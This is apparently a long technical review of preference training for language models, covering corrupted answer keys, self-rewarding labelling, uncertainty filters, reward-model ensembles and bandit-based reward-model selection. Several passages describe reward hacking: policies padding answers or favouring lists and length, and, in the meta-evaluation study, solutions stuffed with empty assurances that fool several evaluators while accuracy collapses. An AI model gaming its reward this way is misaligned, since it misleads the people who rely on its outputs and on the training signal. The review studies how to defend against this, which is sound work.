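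More false positives did not reliably lead to more damage over repeated rounds. Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing 20% of the correct answers in the answer key with "0". The model's average accuracy before training was 17.9%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rate of matching a false "0" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, 2 answers per problem | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
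| DPO, 16 answers per problem | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE, 2 answers plus a correction | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The version with 16 answers matched far more of the false entries, yet ended well ahead of the version with two. Rao and colleagues say this is because two answers produced too few useful pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the corrupted key reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and two answers per problem reached 21.7% with a clean key. The decline in the first row is still a clear example of damage growing from round to round. The false entries were all the same, so they gave the policy a consistent mistake to learn.

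With a clean key and 16 sampled answers, accuracy fell from 21.5% in the first round to 20.7% in the fourth. But when the researchers trained on 5,000 pairs at every setting, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% whether they had sampled 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers. False positives do occur, but on this evidence they affect the trained policy much less than a consistently wrong key does.

PACE, the method in the last row, avoids searching for rare successes. If both answers are wrong, it prompts the policy with one of them and the answer key to produce a corrected solution. It keeps the correction only if the model reaches the same result again from the reasoning with the final answer removed. This filter discards many attempts to justify a false "0". Because PACE needs an answer key, it does not transfer directly to ordinary chat.

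### Models that label their own answers

In a self-rewarding system, the policy also labels the responses it is trained on. Its errors in judging responses can therefore change along with its errors in writing them, and no outside source corrects either.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CREAM* with two models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of that size judged answers poorly when asked for a written verdict, so the researchers used the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt and ranked them by this reward. The researchers then used DPO to train the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

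This creates a feedback loop, because an answer that became more likely in one round gets a high implicit reward in the next, whatever made it more likely. A random labelling error in an early round can therefore become a fixed error in later ones, where it no longer cancels out as fresh noise does. The paper proves that its alternation between labelling and training converges, but such a process can converge on the wrong preferences.

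The table gives average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions.

| Source of labels | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 80.2% | – | 49.4% | – |
| The policy itself | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| The policy, with an added penalty on change | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
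| The policy, with a fixed amount of smoothing | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| The policy, with CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| A separate reward model | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Llama-2's performance collapsed over repeated rounds of training on its own labels, while Llama-3's barely changed. When a separate reward model provided the labels, Llama-2 gained ten points and kept them, so repetition alone did not cause the collapse. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the separate reward model, because the researchers also gave it the correct answers to the training questions.

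CREAM reduces the weight of labels on which successive versions of the policy disagree. It compares the current version's ranking of the five answers to each prompt with the previous version's ranking and computes a consistency rate C, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. The loss is C × L(m) + (1 − C) × L(−m), where L(m) is the loss for the original label and L(−m) is the loss for the flipped label. This is label smoothing with a flip rate of 1 − C. In ordinary self-rewarding training with Llama-3, C was 0.39 and 0.46 in the two comparisons, so successive versions agreed no more than unrelated rankings would. With CREAM, C was 0.73 and 0.92.

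A rise in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because smoothing makes each update smaller and two versions that differ less will naturally agree more. For Llama-2, smoothing by a fixed amount did nearly as well as CREAM, and adding a penalty on change also prevented the collapse. This suggests that limiting updates mattered more than identifying unreliable labels. On Llama-3, using the measured consistency scored about two points higher than fixed smoothing. The policy's accuracy at ranking pairs still did not exceed 70%.

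*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares a model's written verdict with the implicit reward from the same version of the model. The two often conflict, so the method trains them to agree and keeps only the preference pairs on which they do. This improved results, but both judgements come from the same parameters, and the method still keeps pairs that both judge wrongly.

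*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single self-rewarding update from a weak enough starting model has a substantial chance of producing a policy that writes poor answers, but argues that further rounds steadily reduce the dependence on the starting model. Llama-2's losses instead grew, from one point in the first round to eight in the second. Two rounds may be too few for the predicted recovery, or the theory's conditions may not hold for models like this one.

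### Filtering labels by uncertainty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, add a separate filter, called an estimator, to training with a reward model. The estimator is a copy of the early policy, retrained to say whether the label on a pair is right. For each pair it makes ten predictions, each with a different random part of the network switched off. The measure of uncertainty is

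uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If five predictions are 90% and five are 10%, the result is 0.37, which is high. If all ten are 99%, it is zero, and the pair is very likely to enter the training data. But it is also zero if all ten are 50%, meaning the estimator favours neither answer, or if the estimator is confidently wrong every time. The filter therefore catches unstable judgements but misses consistent errors, which are the ones that compound.

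In a test on pairs with known labels, the filter selected fewer wrong labels than other ways of choosing pairs. Its advantage appears to have been only a few percentage points over the simplest good alternative, which takes the pair with the largest gap in reward.

Later rounds of training also added little, even with the filter. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B for three rounds and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. The model won 69.9%, 71.5% and 70.2% of comparisons after the three filtered rounds, against 66.4% for ordinary DPO on the original labelled data. Training once on the pairs from every stage gave 70.4%, about the same as the third round. The filtering did help, since removing the estimator lowered the win rate from 13.0% to 10.8% on the same benchmark with GPT-4's answers as the opponent.

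## Averaging several reward models

A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, hoping that if one member scores an answer too highly, the others won't. This works well against errors that members make separately, but it doesn't reduce errors they share. A developer can't tell from the scores alone how much of the error is shared.

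### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. Coste and colleagues compared it with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

combined reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other options are the median and a majority vote, in which each member picks the better of two answers and the answer with more votes becomes the preferred one.

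The rules give different results when one member's score is far from the others'. The table compares a poor answer with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 7 to a better answer that all four members score at 2. It also compares a good answer with scores of 3, 3, 3 and −1 to a worse one that all four score at 1.

| Rule | Poor answer, one score far too high | Good answer, one score far too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
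| Mean | 2.5, wrongly preferred | 2.0, rightly preferred |
| Minimum | 1.0, rightly rejected | −1.0, wrongly rejected |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.9, rightly rejected | 0.5, wrongly rejected |
| Median | 1.0, rightly rejected | 3.0, rightly preferred |
| Majority vote | 1 vote of 4, rightly rejected | 3 votes of 4, rightly preferred |

The median and the vote get both cases right here, but they would also overrule a lone member that was correct.

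Taking the minimum of the members' scores is more cautious than taking the mean, but it is also noisier. If four members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the error variance is 0.25 for the mean and 0.49 for the minimum. The minimum is worth the extra noise only when large overestimates of reward are the main danger, which becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

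Some rules also need the members' scores to be comparable, but Bradley-Terry training does not fix the overall level of a member's scores for a prompt. Differences in level between members do not affect how the mean or the vote ranks the answers, but the minimum would follow the member with the lowest scores overall. To make the levels comparable, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small term to the training loss in *Helping or Herding* that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

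Weight averaging combines the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to produce a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The originals must all start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their parameters don't correspond and the average is useless.

### How much error the mean removes

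Suppose J reward models each have error variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The sum of their errors has variance Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so the error variance of the mean is

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's variance, σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging four models cuts the variance only to 0.625σ², the same as averaging 1.6 independent models. In general, averaging J models reduces the variance as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones.

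| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 4 models | 10 models | Limit for any number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Real ensembles seem closer to the bottom of this table than the top. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimated that panels of four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The finding that nine language-model judges provide about two independent votes would correspond to a correlation of 0.44.

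The formula treats all models as equally accurate. If three models have error variance 1 and a fourth has variance 9, all with independent errors, the mean of the four has variance (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/16 = 0.75. Dropping the bad model lowers this to 3/9 = 0.33, while using one good model alone gives 1. Averaging all four is therefore more precise than using one good model, but less than half as precise as averaging the three good ones. Weighting each of the four by the inverse of its error variance gives 0.32, only slightly better than dropping the bad model.

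If three good members each have an error variance of 1, a fourth is worth keeping only if its variance is below 2.33. If the good members' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and the fourth model's errors are independent, that limit rises to 4.67. A fairly inaccurate model can thus improve an ensemble if its errors differ from the other members'. The developer needs trusted labels to roughly estimate each member's accuracy.

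Averaging also reduces a fixed error when only some members make it. In the padding example, padded answers are truly 0.3 points worse than unpadded ones. If one of four members overrates padding by 1 point and the others are right, the mean overrates it by 0.25 points and unpadded answers still score higher. If that member overrates padding by 2 points, the mean error is 0.5 points and padded answers score higher.

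Majority voting behaves in much the same way. If five models each label 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five instead mislabel the same 20% of pairs, and each independently labels 87.5% of the rest correctly, each model is still 70% accurate but the majority is right only 79% of the time. Adding more models that mislabel the same 20% cannot raise this above 80%.

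### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when 25% of them were flipped. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

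Under PPO with no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. A small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement between the members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on the mean but only by about 20% with the penalty, which suggests that the policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some members overrated. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

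This set-up favours ensembles. One gold model supplied the true labels and the flips were random, so the data contained no human bias that all five members could learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Some ensembles combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while others combined five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

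On held-out preference data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often preferred different summaries. When two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

The extra variety improved the ensembles. The table shows best-of-n win rates against the starting policy for the largest reward models, which have 3 billion parameters. A larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data, judged the responses.

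| Reward used to choose the answer | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogues, n = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

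The mean did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but in Coste and colleagues' experiments it was the only rule that overoptimised. The number of answers searched probably explains much of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64 answers, while Coste and colleagues chose from up to 12,500 and used much smaller reward models and noisier labels. Extreme overscores matter more under those conditions. This fits with the cautious rules doing slightly better than the mean on summaries when Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest reward models.

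Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 in dialogue experiments with the smallest reward models. The judge's score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. The pretraining-seed ensemble held up far better than the others but still overoptimised. Scores from a second judge, a prompted PaLM-2 model that had not been trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's scores.

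Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers, and running five reward models throughout training takes five times as much compute as running one. Averaging the reward models' weights produces a single model, which avoids the extra compute during training. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned up to ten reward models from one pretrained PaLM model, varying the learning rate, dropout, data order and starting checkpoint. A policy trained with the average of six beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same large model labelled the reward models' training data and judged these comparisons, so the figure measures agreement with that model and would not reveal its biases.

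They also argue that averaging the models' weights handles wrong labels better than averaging their scores. When 25% of the training labels were swapped, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels. It was also more accurate on summaries from new policies, by less than about one percentage point in the example they plot. They explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns only some features of the answers. If a share p of the runs learn a feature, it gets a weight of p when scores are averaged and p² when weights are averaged. Weight averaging therefore keeps 81% of the weight of a feature that nine runs in ten learn, but only 1% for a quirk that one run in ten learns.

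In reinforcement learning, averaging the reward models' weights led to much higher rewards than averaging their scores, as measured by a separate reward model. However, Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models to save computing resources, so the fair comparison is with averaging the weights of two models, which also gave higher rewards. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but did not raise the peak reward. They suspect the peak did not rise because the four extra models were individually less accurate, as in the example of the bad member.

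Weight averaging combines reward models that share a pretrained model, so they lack the kind of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. It also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise.

### Later comparisons

Much of the later work tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three scoring layers to one shared network. Under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the combined model reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. The scoring layers share the same internal features, so any error in those features affects every score.

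In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into the reward model during training. They copy parts of the network into eight "experts", train these on preference data and merge them back into one ordinary model. In PPO runs with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the versions that used four or six experts at a time generally reached higher gold rewards than ensembles of four models under any of Coste and colleagues' three rules. They also did better than weight averaging with three models. The gold reward still declined after its peak.

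These reward models were weak, so the comparison is limited evidence about better ones. In a separate accuracy test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, an ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right on 44.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The three ensemble rules scored between 54.6% and 55.0%, and the best merged model scored 57.6%.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 school maths problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each. The mean chose a correct answer to 12 problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a rule that weights models by their estimated errors each got 13. A method meant to model the reward models' shared influences got 11, and the best single model got 9. Differences of one problem don't show which rule is better. The policy was also weak, with only about 3% of its answers correct. Averaged over all possible panels, five models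 chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The worst-case rule does not require a fixed set of reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This covers errors that no ensemble member makes, but choosing how much correlation to assume requires some knowledge of the true reward.

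### Errors that every member makes

After training policies on their ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that had become much more common. About half of the answers in the dialogue task contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the human-labelled answers, whether preferred or rejected. In the summary task, the average summary length and the longest stretch of text copied from the original post both doubled. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles prevented none of these changes, because every member rewarded them.

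The averaged reward models may disagree mostly about borderline answers similar to their training data. On answers far from that data, they may all extend the same slight tendency. For example, the preferred summaries in the data were only a little longer than the rejected ones, but that was enough for every model to keep rewarding length.

Weight averaging does not help here either, because a feature that every run learns has p = 1, so p² is also 1 and the feature keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too.

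Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the members are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that training finds the exact optimum under the KL penalty. As the number of members n grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward over the whole distribution, with a gap of at most order 1/√n. If that average equals the gold reward, the policy's gold reward approaches what training on the gold reward itself would achieve.

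The theorem requires the members' errors to average to zero for every answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. Members trained on the same preference data do not meet this condition if the data favour long answers, because every member can learn that preference. As the ensemble grows, the policy then converges to the one that the shared error produces. If the members overrate padding by 0.5 points on average, a very large ensemble with β = 0.1 still leads to a policy that pads 45% of its answers, the same share as in the earlier table for a single flawed reward model.

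The rate is also of limited use, because the proof multiplies it by a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly five billion. The theorem therefore establishes what a large ensemble converges to, but it does not help in practice to decide how many members are enough.

### What disagreement can't reveal

Disagreement between members is a tempting measure of how far to trust them. Afrin and Shihab show what it measures. For J equally noisy members with no separate offsets, the expected variance of their scores around the mean is

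σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Adding the error variance of the mean to this gives exactly σ². At a given level of individual accuracy, then, error that does not show up as disagreement stays in the mean. With four members and σ² = 1, the split is as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

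Among ensembles with equally accurate members, the ones that agree most are the least reliable. Low disagreement can mean that all the members are accurate or that they share the same errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores cannot distinguish the two cases. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the member's error, so adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged, even if the amount varies between answers. If four reward models all give padded answers an extra 0.5 points, no calculation on the scores can show whether padding is really worth 0.5 points or all four are wrong in the same way.

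A penalty for disagreement among reward models can protect against one model scoring a response too high, as it did for Coste and colleagues, but not against all of them doing so.

Searching for high scores exploits whatever error is left. Afrin and Shihab consider a policy that writes K answers, from which the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. Let v be the error variance of the mean, and assume that very large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. On average, the mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

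√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt. The expected loss in quality, compared with picking the truly best of the K answers, is at most twice that square root.

The limit grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of answers to choose from. For a single reward model with v = 1, the limit is 2.4 points at K = 16 and 3.3 at K = 256. Averaging four such models with a correlation of 0.5 lowers these figures to 1.9 and 2.6, and the limit then reaches 2.4 points at K = 84 instead of K = 16.

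These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement may be much smaller. They assume that the answers come from a fixed policy, or from a search in which the errors stay just as well behaved after each new answer. Afrin and Shihab caution that training a policy against the ensemble can break this condition. As a policy learns to pad its answers, the average error on those answers rises, and the formula has no term for that increase.

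### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give a clear example of a policy that fools several evaluators at once in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on the GSM8K maths problems without using the answer key. Instead, a language model was asked of each solution, "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that model gave to "Yes". At first this worked nearly as well as training with the key. When the policy judged its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

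With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse. The policy had found styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. The collapse occurred even though averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators assign 90% and one assigns 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 29%.

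Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. When the policy again judged itself, but with the correct answer included in the evaluation prompt for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With correct answers for only 1%, it slipped slightly. So few may have been enough partly because of the logarithm, which gives a very large negative reward to an answer the evaluator confidently rejects. The result comes from one task with exact answers, and a chatbot developer would have to use something less certain, such as expert judgements.

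Afrin and Shihab show that reward models appear to share more error than they do when the source of truth they are compared with, called an anchor, is uncertain. If the anchor has its own random error with variance τ², the apparent shared error rises by τ², because all the models look wrong whenever the anchor is wrong. Disagreement between the models stays the same. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four models are worth 1.5 independent ones, but they used another reward model as the anchor, so the true figure may be higher.

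Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem in principle. The developer measures each member's error against both anchors and keeps only the part that both sets of measurements share, which removes each anchor's own noise. In a simulation, this recovered the true error variance almost exactly. Two suitable anchors are harder to find among real reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors from different model families. The anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one anchor must have been a poor guide to quality.

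## Choosing one reward model for each prompt

A developer with several reward models can also use just one for each prompt. If one model scores maths answers well and another scores stories well, sending each prompt to the right model should give better labels than averaging the two. This takes little more computing than using a single model, and it avoids mixing a bad model's scores into an average. But the selector has to learn which model suits which prompt, and in live training nobody has labelled the answers.

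### Bandit algorithms

Most selectors for preference-based training learn by trial and error with a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of these machines, or arms, with different unknown payouts, and each pull reveals only that arm's payout. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that the gambler has to balance exploration (trying uncertain arms) against exploitation (using the arm that looks best). The usual measure of performance is regret, the payout lost by not always choosing the best arm.

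In a selector, the arms are reward models. The literature calls the payout a reward, but "feedback" avoids confusion with the reward models' scores.

A contextual bandit algorithm uses information such as the prompt to make each choice. An adversarial bandit algorithm makes no assumption about how the rewards for each option change over time, so it still works if somebody manipulates them. Most simpler algorithms assume that each option has a fixed average reward, which is doubtful here because the policy changes throughout training.

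LinUCB is a contextual bandit. It predicts each model's feedback from the context and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score of model k = c·θ_k + α × √( cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c )

Here c is a list of numbers describing the context, and θ_k holds the weights learned for model k. The matrix A_k records the contexts in which the selector has used model k, so the square root is large when the context is unfamiliar. The constant α sets how much the selector explores. After each choice, LinUCB adds c cᵀ to the chosen model's A and (feedback × c) to a running total b, then sets θ = A⁻¹b.

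A simple example has one feature that always equals 1, with A starting at 1, b starting at 0, and α = 1. If model X has been used eight times with average feedback of 0.6, its prediction is 4.8/9 = 0.533 and its bonus is 1/√9 = 0.333, for a total of 0.867. If model Y has been used three times with average feedback of 0.5, its prediction is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and its bonus is 1/√4 = 0.5, for a total of 0.875, so LinUCB chooses Y. If Y then gets feedback of 0.2, its total drops to 0.787 and LinUCB goes back to X.

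The prediction is a weighted sum. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this as restrictive, particularly when prompts shift between domains.

Bandits cope well with noisy feedback. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which is about routing prompts among language models, points out that the arm a bandit settles on depends on how the arms rank by average feedback, not on individual scores. Random errors therefore average out. If the feedback consistently favours the wrong arm, however, more trials make the bandit more likely to settle on it.

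### How LASeR works

LASeR, the selector of Nguyen and colleagues, chooses among four 7-billion-parameter models: Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reads a batch of 16 prompts. LASeR takes the policy's internal vector for the last word-piece of each prompt and averages the 16 vectors to get the context.
2. LinUCB scores the four reward models for this context and picks the highest.
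3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt. The chosen model scores them, and ten random pairs per prompt become preference pairs.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, the loss also includes the term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer.
5. LASeR uses the negative of the training loss as feedback and updates LinUCB's record of the chosen model.

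Before the last update, LASeR rescales the feedback to between 0 and 1 based on past values. Feedback in the lowest fifth of those values becomes 0, feedback in the highest fifth becomes 1, and feedback in between scales linearly.

The selector thus picks a reward model for each batch, not for each prompt. For chat, Nguyen and colleagues built every batch from one category, such as coding or creative writing, so that its prompts had similar requirements. For reasoning, they shuffled the prompts. Averaging the vectors of 16 shuffled prompts produces batch vectors that vary only about a quarter as much as those of single prompts, so LinUCB has little information for distinguishing batches. The team also tried batches of one prompt, which gave similar accuracy but made training much slower.

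Another weakness is that the context comes from the policy. As training changes the policy, the same prompt gets a different vector, but LinUCB keeps the weights it learned from the old vectors.

### LASeR's results

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on three reasoning datasets. "Best by leaderboard" is Zephyr, which had the highest overall RewardBench score of the four.

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
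| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 80.4% | 69.4% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| Single model, best by leaderboard | 84.3% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| Single model, average of the four | 82.6% | 71.6% | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| Random choice for each batch | 84.4% | 72.0% | 67.9% | 74.7% |
| Each model in turn | 83.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 83.1% | 72.7% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
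| Average of scores | 83.0% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 83.3% | 72.0% | 66.9% | 74.1% |
| Pairs with most agreement | 84.0% | 73.9% | 68.4% | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 86.0% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 76.3% |

Qwen was the best single reward model in hindsight, slightly ahead of Zephyr. It averaged 75.1%, 1.2 points below LASeR. LASeR's lead over Zephyr persisted across five seeds, at 1.6 points on StrategyQA, 1.9 on GSM8K and 1.2 on MMLU, with standard deviations below 0.3. The StrategyQA test has only 556 questions, so the 1.6-point lead amounts to about nine questions.

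Averaging the reward models' scores is a weak baseline to compare LASeR against. Each score is the log-probability of a whole answer, and the model whose scores vary most has the most influence on the average. The ensemble that keeps the pairs the models agree on most doesn't have this problem, and it came within a point of LASeR.

On chat prompts, LASeR's policy won 56.3% of comparisons with a policy trained on Zephyr alone, 59.0% with Eurus, 63.5% with Qwen and 66.7% with OLMo. It won 78.3% against random choice among the four. Oddly, random choice did worse against LASeR than any of the four models alone. One possible reason is that random choice ran for longer, which gave the policy more time to exploit the reward models' mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues ran random choice, and using the models in turn, for 25 rounds because both converged slowly, but ran LASeR, the single models and the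 ensembles for 10.

LASeR used Qwen for about half of the maths prompts and favoured OLMo and Eurus for creative writing. These choices match the models' strengths on RewardBench, although the bandit had no access to those scores. The best evidence that LASeR's choices track label quality comes from a test in which Nguyen and colleagues let the trained bandit choose a model for each RewardBench pair. The chosen models' labels were more accurate overall than those of any single model.

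On the reasoning datasets, though, matching models to prompts seems not to have helped. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with Exp3, an adversarial bandit that ignores the prompt, average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 76.3% for LinUCB. A bandit that predicts feedback with a small neural network reached 76.8% but took 10.3 hours to train instead of 5.9.

### The noise tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested LASeR against two kinds of corruption. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost.

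| Corruption | LASeR with LinUCB | LASeR with Exp3 | Each model in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise on scores, s = 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| Irrelevant metrics in the pool | 0.13 | 0.4 | 2.15 |

The first row is hard to interpret. The paper's text gives the dataset as GSM8K, but the figure's caption gives it as RewardBench. The comparison includes no ensemble, although averaging is the obvious defence against independent noise. The paper also doesn't report the flip rate, which may have been very low.

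The noise apparently affected every model's scores alike, so the selector had no clean model to choose. At best, LASeR could select the models whose scores for different responses lie furthest apart, since the same noise flips fewer of their labels. If the test was on GSM8K, with 1,000 questions, LASeR's advantage over using the models in turn is about ten questions, and Exp3's advantage over LinUCB is three.

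The second row is a better test of selection because some of the ROSCOE metrics in the pool were worse than others. Using every metric in turn gives the bad ones a fixed share of the labels, whereas a selector can stop using them. In a related experiment with eight ROSCOE metrics, LASeR averaged 74.7% over the three datasets, and training on the "informativeness" metric alone averaged 74.4%. LASeR achieved this without advance information about which metric was good, but it hardly improved on training with that metric alone.

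### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu see three faults in LASeR. It starts with no information about the reward models, it chooses one model for a whole batch, and in their experiments LinUCB often selected only one model after the first few batches. They suspect this happened because the contexts were too similar and there were too few observations of each model. Their selector, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and starts with information about each model's strengths from human-labelled data.

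Before policy training begins, they run all four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and record which models get each pair right. A small language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt and both answers and produces a vector h. Each reward model n also gets a vector, E_n, and its predicted strength on the pair is h·E_n. When model n labels a pair correctly and model m does not, training reduces

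−log σ( h·E_n − h·E_m )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to reward models instead of answers. Preference pairs that all the models get right, or all get wrong, provide no signal for this loss, so a second loss trains the system to predict separately whether each model is right.

During policy training, BayesianRouter uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a normal distribution over each reward model's weights, initially centred on E_n. For every pair, it draws random weights for each model from these distributions and picks the model with the highest score. When a model's weights are uncertain, its draws vary widely, so the router sometimes picks it and gathers more data about it.

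For one feature that always equals 1, with the variance of the feedback set to 1, a model's estimated score after n uses with average feedback f is

(μ/v + n × f) / (1/v + n)

where μ is the starting estimate and v its variance. Wu and Lu set v to 0.02, so in this simple case the starting estimate counts for as much as 50 observations. A model that starts at 0.8 and then averages 0.4 over 50 uses ends up at 0.6.

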